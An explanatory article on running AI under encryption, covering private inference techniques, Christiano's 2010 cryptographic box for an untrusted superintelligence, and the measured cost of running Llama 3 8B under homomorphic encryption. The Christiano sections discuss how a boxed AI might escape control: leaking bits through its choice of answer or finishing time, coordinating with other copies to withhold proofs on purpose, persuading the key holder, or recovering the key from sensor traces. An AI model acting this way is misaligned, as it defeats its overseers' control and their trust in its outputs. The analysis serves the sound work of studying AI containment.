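# Running AI systems under encryption to contain or verify them

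## What each kind of protected computation hides, and from whom

Protected computation is a family of methods for running a program without showing all of its data to everyone involved. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to work with it, and whoever controls the computer can then read it. Some protected computation methods let a machine compute on data it cannot read. Others let a program's owner prove what the program did while keeping its contents secret. Most of the methods rely on mathematics, but one relies on special processor hardware.

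Researchers have proposed three uses for these methods in AI: containing a system that nobody has reason to trust, testing a model whose owner will not hand it over, and proving which model produced an answer. A method that suits one use can be useless for another. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises anyone considering such techniques to start with a clear statement of the problem, not with the technique, advice that Schneier (2025) quotes with approval in *NCSC Guidance on "Advanced Cryptography"*. For a language model, the problem is mostly about who holds which secret.

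### A language model as arithmetic

A language model continues a piece of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by large tables of numbers (matrix multiplication) and applies a few other functions. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software uses the scores to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one. Running a trained model this way is called inference.

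The numbers in the tables are the weights. They are set by training, and they determine what the model computes, together with the architecture, which is the order and shape of the operations. The largest models of 2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI company Anthropic. Architectures are fairly standard and often public. The weights are the result of expensive data collection and training, so they are usually what a company wants to keep secret.

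Most of the work in a layer consists of additions and multiplications, the two operations that cryptographic methods handle best. A single pass through GPT-2, a small model from 2019, takes more than 100 million multiplications (Wang, 2026, *NanoZK*). The remaining functions, which are nonlinear, are harder to handle because they involve exponentials and divisions, so the designer of a protected system has to approximate them or look up their values in a table. The usual ones are softmax, which turns scores into proportions that add up to one; GELU, a smooth curve that lets positive numbers through and pushes negative ones towards zero; and layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard range (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026, *Hollow-LLM Attack*).

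### Four parties and their secrets

Suppose a hospital wants to ask a company's model a question about a patient. The company trained the model and runs it on computers rented from a cloud provider. A regulator wants to know whether the model is fit for medical use. In this example, the company is the weight owner, the cloud provider is the host, the hospital is the user, and the regulator is the auditor.

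Without protection, the machine that runs the model needs both the question and the weights in readable form. The machine's host has the most access to them. Cohere's *Security Model*, the AI company's documentation for one of its products, warns that an infrastructure provider can ordinarily read anything in its machines' memory.

The hospital wants to hide the question and the answer from the host and, if possible, from the company too. The company wants to hide its weights from everybody else. Money is one reason, but *Exploring Fully Homomorphic Encryption* gives the example of a spam filter whose provider keeps the method secret because spammers who knew it could evade the filter more easily. The host has little to hide, but it can win customers by showing that it cannot see their data. The auditor needs results it can rely on, and may also need to hide its test questions from the company,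 which could otherwise prepare the model for them.

One organisation can fill several roles. A company with its own data centre is also the host. If the hospital runs the model on its own machines, the hospital is both user and host, and the company must protect its weights from its customer. Much of the research deals with only two parties, a client with a question and a server that both owns and runs the model. This two-party case is enough to define most of the techniques.

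### Five techniques

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, or ciphertexts. The hospital encrypts its question, keeps the key and sends the ciphertext to the company. The company runs the model on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted answer that only the hospital can decrypt into readable form, or plaintext. *Fully-Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)*, a reference page from the US standards agency NIST, gives the defining property. If c = Enc(m) is the encryption of a message m, and c′ = Eval(c, f) is the result of evaluating a function f on c, then Dec(c′) = f(m). Decrypting c′ therefore gives the same result as applying f to m directly. Some schemes support only one operation. In textbook RSA encryption, the ciphertext of x is x^e for a fixed exponent e (keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number). Since x^e · y^e = (xy)^e, anyone can multiply two encrypted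 numbers without learning either, but there is no comparable way to add them. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) works for any computable function.

In multi-party computation (MPC), several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. They commonly do this by splitting each input into secret shares, each of which looks like a random number on its own. For example, the owner of the number 7 can split it into 61 and 46, which add up to 107, or 7 if counting restarts from zero after 99. The hospital can split its question and the company its model weights in this way. They then exchange messages to run the model on the shares, and the hospital combines the shares of the answer. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) defines the goal this way: the hospital gets the answer without learning the weights, and the company learns nothing about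 the question. Alternatively, the two can give their shares to a group of outside computers, in which case the secrets stay safe unless enough of those computers pool their shares.

A commitment is a short value that the company publishes to commit itself to a particular set of weights without revealing them. Outsiders cannot work out the weights from the value, and the company cannot later find different weights that match it. The company can make a commitment with a cryptographic hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint. A commitment does no computation itself, but it can be used to check that the model a regulator tested in March is the one that answered a hospital in June.

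A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The company, as prover, sends its answer with a proof that running the weights it publicly committed to on this question gives this answer. The hospital or the regulator, as verifier, checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen, 2023) lists three requirements: completeness, meaning an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement; soundness, meaning a cheating prover has practically no chance of convincing the verifier of a false one; and zero-knowledge, meaning the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

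The secure enclave, the hardware technique, is an isolated part of a processor whose memory even the machine's own operating system cannot read. The hospital's question and the company's weights arrive encrypted. The enclave decrypts both, runs the model at roughly normal speed and encrypts the answer before it leaves. The hardware also issues an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running. The parties therefore have to trust the chip's maker and know that the code is harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to inspect the source code and confirm that the program in the enclave was built from it. In their design, that program is a general loader that can run many different models. An attestation of the loader's code does not by itself identify the weights, so the enclave would also have to report a fingerprint of the weights it loaded.

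### Hiding is different from proving

3MI Labs' *COED Technologies*, a lecture on these methods, points out that a customer who sends data to a cloud trusts it not to look at the data and to do the computation honestly. The first property is usually called confidentiality, and the second correctness or integrity. The techniques differ in which of the two they protect.

| Technique | Who can read the question | Who can read the weights | Evidence that the right program ran |
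|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Hospital | Company | None |
| Multi-party computation | Hospital | Company | Only in protocols built to withstand cheating, and then only for the participants |
| Zero-knowledge proof with a commitment | Hospital and company | Company | A proof that others can check |
| Secure enclave | Hospital, and the code in the enclave | Company, and the code in the enclave | A signed attestation, if the hardware is sound |

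*The hospital's question to the company's model, with the company as its own host. Some protocols, and most extensions, hide or prove more.*

Encryption alone does not show that the host ran the right program. Suppose the company advertises a large model but runs a small one. The hospital decrypts a fluent answer and cannot tell from the ciphertext which model the company ran. Wang lists ways a host could save money: running a cheaper model, storing the weights at lower precision, or returning an old answer from a cache.

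A proof alone hides the model's weights from the people who check it, but it doesn't hide the patient's question from the company. The company has to run the model on the question to produce the answer and the proof, and in Wang's system it reads the question unencrypted, as any ordinary cloud service would.

Secrecy and correctness are also less separate than the table suggests, because a host can sometimes break the encryption by computing the wrong thing. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023) explain how in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. A dishonest server sends back a malformed ciphertext that decrypts properly under some keys but not others, and watches how the client reacts. If the client complains or asks for a second run, the server learns something about the key. Over many rounds it may recover the whole key, so even a hospital that cares only about secrecy has a reason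 to care about correctness.

Designers can combine the methods, for instance by adding a zero-knowledge proof that the company carried out the encrypted computation properly. Bontekoe and colleagues counted 37 schemes that join some form of privacy with some form of verification. But a correct computation can still start from false inputs, and they found only one recent scheme among the 37 that also dealt with this. Viand and colleagues give the example of a private database search, where the server can delete some entries, search the rest, and supply a valid proof that it searched correctly. A language model's weights raise the same problem. A commitment stops the company from changing the weights later, but it does not show that they were the right ones. Gong and colleagues stress that the proof ties an answer to whatever weights the company committed to, not to any outside reference model.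 A valid proof also does not show that the model's medical advice is good, because a bad model can be run correctly.

### Who might cheat, and what else leaks

Security claims depend on assumptions about how the parties will behave. An honest-but-curious party (called "semi-honest" in many papers) follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the data it handles. A malicious party may also break the protocol, for example by sending false messages, running a different program or stopping halfway.

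Research on private inference commonly assumes that all parties follow the protocol, according to the survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), which adds that existing work holds up less well against malicious parties. Newer systems such as *EncFormer* (2026), which combines homomorphic encryption with MPC, still assume this of both client and server. The assumption may be reasonable between hospitals that pool their own records under a contract. It is harder to defend where one side gains by cheating, and an outside attacker can take control of even a well-meaning host's machines. Work on proofs has to assume that the prover may cheat, since a prover trusted to follow the protocol would not need to prove that it had.

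Even when the encryption is sound, information can escape through a side channel, which is a physical effect of the computation such as its timing, power use or radiation. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, inferred the topic of users' questions to chatbots from the size and timing of encrypted packets, without decrypting them. Someone listening on the hospital's line could use the same method to find out what its doctors are asking about. Enclaves also have side channels, for example in the processor's cache, and security proofs for cryptographic protocols often do not cover them.

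All five techniques let the hospital read the output, as they are meant to. This also leaks information, because a user who asks enough questions can learn a good deal about a model from its outputs alone.

Protection also slows computation down. Overhead is the time a protected computation takes divided by the time the same computation takes unprotected, so an overhead of ten turns one second of computing into ten. The source of the overhead depends on the method. In homomorphic encryption, the host has to do slow arithmetic on very large ciphertexts, while MPC needs simpler arithmetic but a great deal of communication. With zero-knowledge proofs, most of the work usually goes into making the proof, and checking it takes comparatively little.

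### Three questions about AI

Encryption might also help contain an untrusted AI. Here the host is honest and the program may be the adversary, whereas in the hospital's case the program is harmless and the people around it are suspect. Paul Christiano suggested in 2010 running such a program inside homomorphic encryption, so that its output stays unreadable until the holder of the key decrypts it. The remaining difficulty is that the key holder has to judge which outputs are safe to release.

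An auditor who tests a model without seeing its weights must allow for the possibility that the company is malicious, since it profits from a good result. The auditor needs to know that the tests ran as described and that the company did not substitute a better-behaved model for the one it sells.

A customer who runs a model on an untrusted cloud cannot tell whether an output really came from the model they specified. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. Two governments that had agreed to limits on AI would face a harder version of it, because each would want evidence about the other's computers without opening its own to inspection.

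## Christiano's 2010 proposal: an untrusted AI inside homomorphic encryption

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, Paul Christiano suggested encrypting a dangerous AI's code and running it in encrypted form to protect the world from it. People usually encrypt a computation to protect the data from whoever runs the computer. Christiano called himself a cryptographer at the time and only later became an AI safety researcher. The post contains a design and an argument for its security, but no experiment.

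Christiano's example is Hal, an imaginary program that can improve itself and is much more capable than people. Its operators do not trust it, but they want it to design a "friendly" AI, one that acts in humanity's interest. Christiano thought that cutting the network cable would not be enough, because every running computer gives off heat and radiation, and it is hard to say what a superhuman program could do with them. He assumed that researchers already had an automatic test for friendliness, and asked how the operators could run Hal so that only a tested answer gets out. After early readers objected to that assumption, he added that the same cryptographic box would work for any problem whose answer a computer can check.

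### The scheme, step by step

The scheme needs a form of fully homomorphic encryption with two keys: a public key, which is enough to encrypt data and compute on them, and a secret key for decryption. Unlike in the hospital example, the encrypted data include the program. This is possible because an interpreter is a program that takes other programs as input data and runs them. The interpreter stays in plaintext, and everything it works on is encrypted.

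1. The operators generate the two keys and keep the secret key far from the computer that will run the AI.
2. They use the public key to encrypt the AI's code and whatever information about the world it needs.
3. The computer runs the encrypted AI for a fixed time. The AI writes its answer to an output area, which is encrypted like everything else.
4. The operators delete the AI and keep only the encrypted answer.
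5. The computer runs the test on the encrypted answer. The result is a single encrypted bit, pass or fail.
6. The key holder decrypts that bit. After a fail, everything else stays encrypted. After a pass, the key holder also decrypts the approved result.

For a mathematical problem, the approved result is the answer. In Hal's case, the answer is the code of a new AI, which the computer also runs under encryption. The key holder decrypts only the message this second AI produces.

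An interpreter that cannot read its data has to do work that an ordinary interpreter could skip. To run "if b, then x, otherwise y" without knowing whether b is 1 or 0, it computes both x and y and combines them as b·x + (1 − b)·y, which equals x when b is 1 and y when b is 0. A commenter pointed out to Christiano that, for similar reasons, every memory access may have to touch every memory location. Kun (2024) adds that an encrypted program must always take at least as many steps as its slowest possible input would need, since stopping early would reveal something about the input. These requirements make the method extremely slow, but they help with containment because the AI cannot send a signal by finishing early or late. The host learns only how long the code is and how many steps it ran.

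### Why the AI cannot signal through the hardware

Christiano's security argument relies on the standard definition of secure encryption. If an attacker receives the encryption of one of two messages and has to guess which, no feasible method should do noticeably better than guessing at random.

Let the two messages be the AI and a harmless program of the same length. Suppose the AI could affect something outside the computer while running under encryption. For example, a radio receiver in the next room might sound an alarm with probability p when the computer runs the encrypted AI, and with probability q when it runs the encrypted harmless program. An attacker could then run the unknown ciphertext and guess "AI" if the alarm sounds and "harmless" if it doesn't. If each program is equally likely, the guess is right with probability ½p + ½(1 − q), or ½ + (p − q)/2. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1,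 the attacker is right 90% of the time, which breaks the encryption. So if the encryption is secure, p and q must be almost equal, both for this alarm and for any other effect that an observer could feasibly detect.

This is a stronger guarantee than an isolated room can give. The computer still gives off heat and radiation that depend on the numbers it handles, but those numbers are ciphertexts. To anyone without the key, a scheming AI's ciphertexts look like those of a program that adds random numbers, so the operators do not have to list the physical channels or block them one by one.

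The argument also accounts for the AI's intelligence, because the imagined attacker runs the AI as part of the attack. If the AI could break the encryption from inside, the attacker could break it too. The underlying mathematical problem therefore has to be hard for the AI as well as for human cryptographers, and nobody has proved that it is.

One commenter suggested a way the AI might still get a message out. If it knew the public key, it might try values until it found some whose ciphertexts spelled the message, then compute with those values while someone watched the machine. This could work against textbook RSA, because a given plaintext always produces the same ciphertext, and it is easy to find plaintexts whose ciphertexts begin with a chosen pattern. Christiano answered that homomorphic encryption has to be randomised. As long as the operators keep the random numbers secret, the AI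 cannot predict what its own data look like when encrypted.

### Whether an encrypted model understands its data

The encrypted program computes the same function as the original and processes the content in the same way, so encryption does not stop a model from understanding its inputs and outputs.

A very small model shows why. It multiplies its input by its one weight, 3, subtracts 5, and answers "positive" if the result is above zero. Given the input 2, the plain model computes 6, then 1, then "positive". The encrypted model starts from ciphertexts of 3 and 2, and the computer turns these into a ciphertext of 6, then of 1, then of "positive". The values under the encryption match the plain model's at every step. Likewise, if a pattern of numbers inside a large model represents the fact that a text is about a hospital, the same pattern is there under the encryption. Small differences can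 arise where the encrypted version has to approximate a nonlinear function, but they don't turn the text into gibberish.

The host cannot read the computation it runs. The model receives only the data that the operators encrypt and feed to it, and it cannot inspect the machine it runs on. Its output is unreadable until somebody decrypts it with the secret key.

Andrew Trask, a machine learning researcher who posts as iamtrask (2017), wrote in a widely read tutorial that for a homomorphically encrypted AI, the outside world is encrypted too. A human with the key could choose to unlock either the AI itself or single predictions, which Trask thought would give people power over a superintelligence.

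Trask's own demonstration contradicts the claim about the outside world. He encrypted the weights of a small neural network, with eight units in its middle layer, and trained it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, but he left the reviews unencrypted. The encryption scheme allowed arithmetic between plain and encrypted numbers. Trask replaced the one function that needed more than ordinary arithmetic, an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid, with the first few terms of a series. After 1,042 reviews, at about two a second, the network had labelled 75.6% of them correctly. If the network had been unable to interpret the reviews, its accuracy would have stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

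Trask was right about the outputs. The network's predictions were encrypted, and he had to decrypt them to see how training was going. Encrypting the weights also helps prevent theft, since a company could have its model trained on somebody else's data without giving the model away, but this protects the model from people rather than the reverse. An AI can compute with encrypted sensor data without having the key, so it could still work out which actions would serve its goals. One reader supposed otherwise in *Building Safe A.I*, a LessWrong discussion of the tutorial. Another reader made the better point that a superintelligence might persuade the key holder to let it out.

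A more recent proposal, *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, relies on a similar idea. It would run an AI under homomorphic encryption and divide the key among several custodians. If the AI behaved badly, they would destroy enough of the pieces that the AI could no longer understand or manipulate the world. Destroying the key would make the AI's outputs permanently unreadable and, under this design, stop new readable data from going in. But it would not scramble the data already inside, so the AI would keep working with that data if the host kept the computer running.

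### How much information gets out

The security argument covers everything until somebody uses the secret key. After that, the operators can put an upper limit on how much information they release, because a choice among N possible outcomes can carry at most log₂N bits.

If the key holder decrypts only the verdict, the run has two possible outcomes and releases at most one bit. If the key holder also decrypts an approved answer, the AI can convey information by its choice of answer, unless only one answer can pass the test. If 1,024 different answers can pass, the run has 1,025 possible outcomes, counting failure, and releases at most log₂1,025 bits, or just over 10.

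The filter must also report at a fixed time. In a follow-up post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Christiano proposed that the filter accept an answer during, for example, the first ten minutes and always report after exactly ten. If it reported as soon as the AI finished, the AI could convey another 9 bits by choosing which of the 600 seconds to finish in.

Ten bits are too few for a persuasive message, but they are enough to pick the worst of a thousand acceptable designs. Longer answers give the AI more room to do harm. Christiano's example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2010. A proof can be valid in every line and still contain an encoded threat to its readers. The problem is greatest in Hal's original task, where safety depends almost entirely on the test because the number of programs that would count as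 a friendly AI may be astronomically large.

The follow-up post tried to remove the choice by using many runs and decrypting only the verdicts. The operators would ask one AI for a proof of length 1, a fresh AI for a proof of length 2, and so on until one passed. Then they would ask whether any proof of that length begins with 0, and continue digit by digit. This would give them the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs that the AIs could find, and no single AI would have picked it. A more efficient version would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long.

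The scheme's weakness is that an AI can fail on purpose by withholding a proof it has, though it cannot pass without a valid one. Christiano wanted to prevent this by building AIs that cared more about an immediate reward for passing than about anything that might happen later. Commenters replied that the AIs could all reason in the same way and, without communicating, withhold every proof except one that served them jointly. The bits from repeated runs therefore add up, so a hundred verdicts can carry a hundred bits. Christiano came to agree that the scheme did not work, though he thought the earlier post on the box had held up surprisingly well.

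An AI could influence its operators without a channel for sending them messages. One commenter imagined it creating humanlike minds inside the box that would die when the operators switched it off. Nobody outside would see this happen, but the operators could predict it, and that might be enough to sway them. Christiano told another reader with a similar worry that an AI able to sway people without communicating could do so before anyone had built it, and that the box does not make this worse.

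### Whether the test can do its job

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that a friendly AI is much harder to build than any other kind of AI, replied first. He thought it very unlikely that people would learn to verify an AI handed to them by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. The proof methods he had in mind were meant to show that an AI started by well-meaning programmers kept the same goals each time it rewrote itself. Checking a finished AI from a hostile source would take much stronger methods.

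Christiano answered that verifying a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and that the superintelligence could find the proof. People would only need a formal language for defining "friendly" and a program to check each line of the proof. He granted that this might be as hard as the original problem, because nobody knew how to define friendliness formally.

Later work in software engineering lends his argument some support. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) presented AI systems that write programs together with machine-checked proofs that the programs are correct. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, and the checking took only about 300 lines of Python. But each task came with a formal statement of what the program should do. No such statement exists for friendliness, and a proof checker cannot supply one. Yudkowsky's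 objection is therefore stronger against Hal's task than against narrower uses of the box, such as asking for the proof of a theorem that somebody has already written down.

One commenter on the follow-up post estimated that very good code has about one error per 10,000 lines, which would give a 300-line checker a 3% chance of containing an error. That chance is low for ordinary software, but a superhuman program may be searching for this error. Because the checker also runs under encryption, an AI that fooled it could turn a fail into a pass but could not take over the computer through it.

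Another commenter suggested using several tests with different designs. If the AI has a 50% chance of fooling each of two tests, and the chances are independent, it has only a 25% chance of fooling both. A sceptic replied that nobody could know the chances were independent, since two teams of programmers may well make the same mistake.

A different objection comes from the theory of computation. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm humans. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect harm-checker existed. Take any program T with input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I and then does something harmful. The new program causes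 harm exactly when T stops, so the harm-checker could tell whether any T stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

The theorem is correct, but Christiano's test does not have to identify harm perfectly. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy blocks it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. A cryptographic box can block harmless answers as well. Its test can reject anything without a valid proof, including every program whose behaviour is impossible to decide. It will reject many good answers, which wastes time and computing power but lets nothing dangerous out. Christiano made much the same point in 2010, saying that the test only has to recognise safe programs of some special form, which researchers can make as narrow as they like.

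The paper acknowledges that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, for instance in train scheduling, but it expresses doubt that this can help with a superintelligence, which would have to be a general-purpose program that takes in the state of the whole world. This difficulty is serious if the answer in the box is an AI that people mean to release, but it matters much less if the answer is a proof, because the test then has to examine only a finite piece of text. The theorem also assumes that the first stage, running T on I, harms nobody because the computation is isolated from the world, and a cryptographic box is an attempt to provide that isolation.

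### The key and the people who hold it

Somebody has to use the secret key at least once, to decrypt the verdict. Any computation with the key may leak traces of it, and Christiano worried that a powerful enough AI could reconstruct the key from detailed sensor data. The security argument would then fail, because it assumes that the key stays isolated.

As a simple partial remedy, the operators could collect all the data before generating the key and add nothing later. The AI receives only what the operators feed it, and recordings made before the key existed cannot contain traces of it. Decrypting the verdict would still give off traces of the key, but by then the first AI has been deleted. In Hal's case a second AI may be running, though only one that has passed the test.

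Christiano's own suggestions were more exotic. One was to run the computations that used the key on a quantum computer, which he thought could probably guarantee that no trace escaped. Another was to destroy the full key and keep a limited one that could decrypt only an approved answer.

A limited key would also help guard against human curiosity. A commenter pointed out that nothing in the basic scheme stops the key holder from decrypting a rejected answer just to read it, and Christiano agreed that this was a problem. Homomorphic encryption does not provide a limited key, though. That would take something closer to obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it and read its output without learning how it works. Other cryptographers had already proved that no method can do this perfectly for every program. Christiano thought a limited key was probably impossible on ordinary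 computers and had some evidence that a quantum version could exist, but his post did not include a construction. The kill-switch proposal would keep its key inside a program protected by a weaker form of obfuscation, and lists theft of the key as one of its risks.

*FHE can't save us* (2024), a critique on LessWrong, accepts that a cryptographic box would work in principle if the test were sound. It objects that whoever holds the keys would decide whether and when a superintelligent system enters the world, and that this power might be as dangerous as the AI. Dividing the key among several parties would spread the power but would require even more computation.

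### What the overseers cannot see

The encryption that stops the AI from sending signals also stops its overseers from monitoring it. AI developers normally look for trouble by reading a model's intermediate text, measuring its internal values, or pausing it partway through to inspect it. With a cryptographic box, they would see only ciphertext. Christiano noted that an observer could not even tell whether the AI had given up and gone idle. If the single output bit indicated failure, the operators could not tell from it whether the problem was too hard, the AI had refused to cooperate, or they had made a mistake in the set-up.

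Overseers could recover some insight by running their monitoring tools under encryption too. *FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024) proposes using homomorphic encryption for model evaluation and for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In a cryptographic box, a monitor could examine the encrypted numbers inside the AI, and the key holder could decrypt only the monitor's conclusion. But the AI may be able to influence that conclusion, so it has to be counted in the total leakage. A monitor that reports one bit every minute releases up to 1,440 bits a day. The overseers would also have to decide beforehand what to look for, whereas much of the work on a misbehaving model is following up on unexpected findings.

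Modern AI makes this harder, because developers train their models instead of writing them line by line. A model trained in the ordinary way has already run unencrypted many times before anyone encrypts it. *FHE can't save us* therefore describes encrypting the whole process, from training to the final safety tests, and decrypting only if the finished model passes. Developers would then have to train the model without seeing its progress. The critique also estimates that homomorphic encryption makes computation a thousand to a million times slower, and concludes that no company would accept this voluntarily.

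Christiano seems to have lost faith in the idea too. In a later comment under *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption*, a writer who refers to the 2010 post as his own says that even a tenfold slowdown would probably be too much. He expects AI systems to cause plenty of trouble through ordinary, widespread use well before an AI confined to a box could do anything transformative. He would rather address the side channels through protection with much less overhead and caution about how people use an AI's outputs.

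## Llama 3 8B run under homomorphic encryption: method and cost

In 2026 several research groups ran Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, under homomorphic encryption and published their timings. These timings provide a test of the claim that encryption slows an AI down by a factor of a thousand to a million. On one H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, the fastest system took 94.5 seconds to process a 128-token prompt. Without encryption, the same GPU needs 5 to 30 milliseconds.

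These systems all encrypt the user's data but leave the weights readable. That suits a hospital that wants to hide its question from a cloud provider. A cryptographic box would have to encrypt the weights as well, which takes more computation.

### Encryption with noise

The systems use CKKS, a 2017 homomorphic encryption scheme named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. CKKS works with approximate numbers, which is acceptable because neural networks tolerate small errors. It hides each number behind a much larger masking number that only the key holder can remove, and adds a little random noise.

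A toy version has a single number, 7, as its key and keeps only the last five digits of every result. To encrypt 3, the key holder multiplies it by a scale of 100, which gives 300. The key holder then picks a random number, say 41,236, and multiplies it by the key. The last five digits of the product, 88,652, are the mask. Adding 300 and a noise of 2 to the mask gives 88,954, so the ciphertext is the pair (41,236, 88,954). To decrypt it, the key holder recomputes the mask and subtracts it from 88,954, which leaves 302. Dividing by the scale gives 3.02, close to the original 3.

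Without the noise, anyone who knew a few messages and their ciphertexts could find the key with school algebra. A real key is a list of 65,536 numbers, and the security of CKKS depends on the assumption that nobody can solve such a large system of equations with noise in it.

Suppose that 2 encrypts to (67,305, 71,334), with a noise of −1. A host without the key can add the two pairs to get (8,541, 60,288), which decrypts to 501, or 5.01. Multiplication is harder because the product of two pairs involves the square of the key. The key holder therefore publishes a value called an evaluation key, which the host uses to turn the product back into an ordinary pair. That pair encrypts about 302 × 199 = 60,098, which represents 6.01 because the scale has grown from 100 to 10,000.

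The host divides the ciphertext by 100 to stop the scale from growing, a step called rescaling. This brings the hidden number back to about 601, but it also shrinks the range, so counting restarts after 999. Another multiplication by 2 would need room for about 120,000, so the number would wrap round many times and be lost. The toy ciphertext therefore allows only one multiplication. Real ciphertexts have a much larger range. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses settings that allow 13 multiplications in a row before the range runs out.

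### Many numbers in one ciphertext

With a key of this size, a real CKKS ciphertext holds a list of up to 32,768 numbers. The host can add two encrypted lists, multiply them position by position, or rotate a list by a fixed number of places, but it cannot pick out a single number directly.

These three operations are enough for matrix multiplication. For example, suppose the host needs to multiply a table with the rows (2, 1) and (4, 3) by an encrypted list (5, 6). The correct product is (2·5 + 1·6, 4·5 + 3·6) = (16, 38). The host multiplies the table's main diagonal (2, 3) by the list, which gives (10, 18). It rotates the list to (6, 5) and multiplies it by the other diagonal (1, 4), which gives (6, 20). It then adds the two results to get (16, 38).

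Rotations are slow, and a result may come out in a different order than the next step needs. Much of the research is therefore about packing, or deciding which number goes into which position of which ciphertext. Packing can change the running time severalfold without changing the model's answer.

### One layer of the model

Llama 3 8B represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and passes it through 32 layers. A layer works as follows:

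1. It rescales the list to a standard size, using a variant of layer normalisation.
2. It multiplies the list by three tables of weights, which gives three new lists called the query, the key and the value. (This key has nothing to do with encryption.)
3. It multiplies each token's query by the keys of that token and the earlier ones, which gives a relevance score for each.
4. Softmax turns the scores into proportions, and the layer uses these to blend the values.
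5. It multiplies the blend by another table of weights and adds the result to the original list.
6. It normalises the list again, widens it to 14,336 numbers with two more tables, applies a smooth curve called SiLU, shrinks it back with a last table, and adds the result to the list.

When the host multiplies by a table of weights, the weights are unencrypted and the numbers they multiply are encrypted. In steps 3 and 4, both inputs to the multiplication are encrypted, because queries, keys and values all depend on the user's text.

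The nonlinear functions are harder because CKKS can only add and multiply. The designer has to replace each function with a polynomial, which is accurate only over a limited range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 is almost equal to e^x at x = 0.1, but at x = −5 it gives 8.5 instead of 0.007. A wider range needs a polynomial of higher degree, which uses up more multiplications.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Themis. Its designers ran the model on sample texts to see how large the inputs to each function become, then widened the ranges by a fifth as a safety margin. They also transformed the weights to spread a few extreme values over many positions, which narrows the ranges without changing the model's output. They then tested how much error the model tolerates, which let them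 cut the combined degree of the SiLU polynomials over the 32 layers from 2,048 to 736.

To compute softmax, Themis first divides the scores by a power of two, so that a low-degree polynomial is enough, and then reverses the division one doubling at a time. Each doubling squares the tokens' proportions and divides each square by the sum of the squares. For example, if the halved scores give two tokens proportions of 0.75 and 0.25, squaring gives 0.5625 and 0.0625, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.9 and 0.1, the correct proportions for the full scores. Most layers need two doublings, and the last layer needs five.

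ROSETTA, a system by Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026), uses lookup tables for some of the functions. It converts the ciphertext from CKKS to TFHE, which encrypts one number at a time and can look up any function's value in a stored table. This suits the division in softmax, which needs only one reciprocal for a whole list of scores. On an ordinary processor, a reciprocal took 4.8 seconds with the table and 45.5 seconds with repeated CKKS multiplications. The exponentials stay in CKKS, which can process thousands of them at once.

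The approximations seem to do little harm to the model. Fan and colleagues found that the polynomials raised perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 12.67 to 12.79. They measured this without encryption, on eight short samples. Their paper leaves the figure for the encrypted model blank, and its only evidence for the full encrypted run is one prompt, which gave the expected next token in all three repetitions.

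### Bootstrapping

A 32-layer model needs far more than 13 multiplications in a row, so the host has to restore the range of its ciphertexts during the computation. This step, called bootstrapping, does not require the secret key.

In the toy example, rescaling left a hidden 601 in a range of 1,000. The host can start treating the ciphertext as one with a large range again, but decrypting it would then give 601 plus or minus an unknown multiple of 1,000, because multiples of 1,000 no longer wrap round to zero. To remove that multiple, the host evaluates a polynomial under encryption that approximates the remainder after division by 1,000. The ciphertext then hides about 601 in a large range, and the program can continue.

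Evaluating the polynomial also uses up multiplications. In Cachemir, a system by Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), bootstrapping takes 15 levels, each allowing one multiplication, and leaves 13 for the model. The host also needs extra evaluation keys, including an encryption of the secret key under itself, which cryptographers assume is safe to publish.

Bootstrapping is by far the slowest single operation. In Kanpak and Unat's system it took 368 milliseconds on an H100, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) cut this to 19.5 milliseconds in *Cerium* on the same type of GPU, with different settings and a compiler that merges many small operations into larger ones. Their version of Llama 3 8B needs 5,890 bootstraps to process a 128-token prompt.

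### Measured times for a prompt

Fan and colleagues began with the packing method of THOR, a 2025 system for BERT, an older and smaller language model. When they adapted it to Llama 3 8B, preparing the weights was the main delay. Even unencrypted weights must be converted to the CKKS format before the host can multiply ciphertexts by them, and the THOR layout needed 425,984 separately prepared pieces for each layer. This preparation took 28 of the 44 seconds spent on matrix products in one layer.

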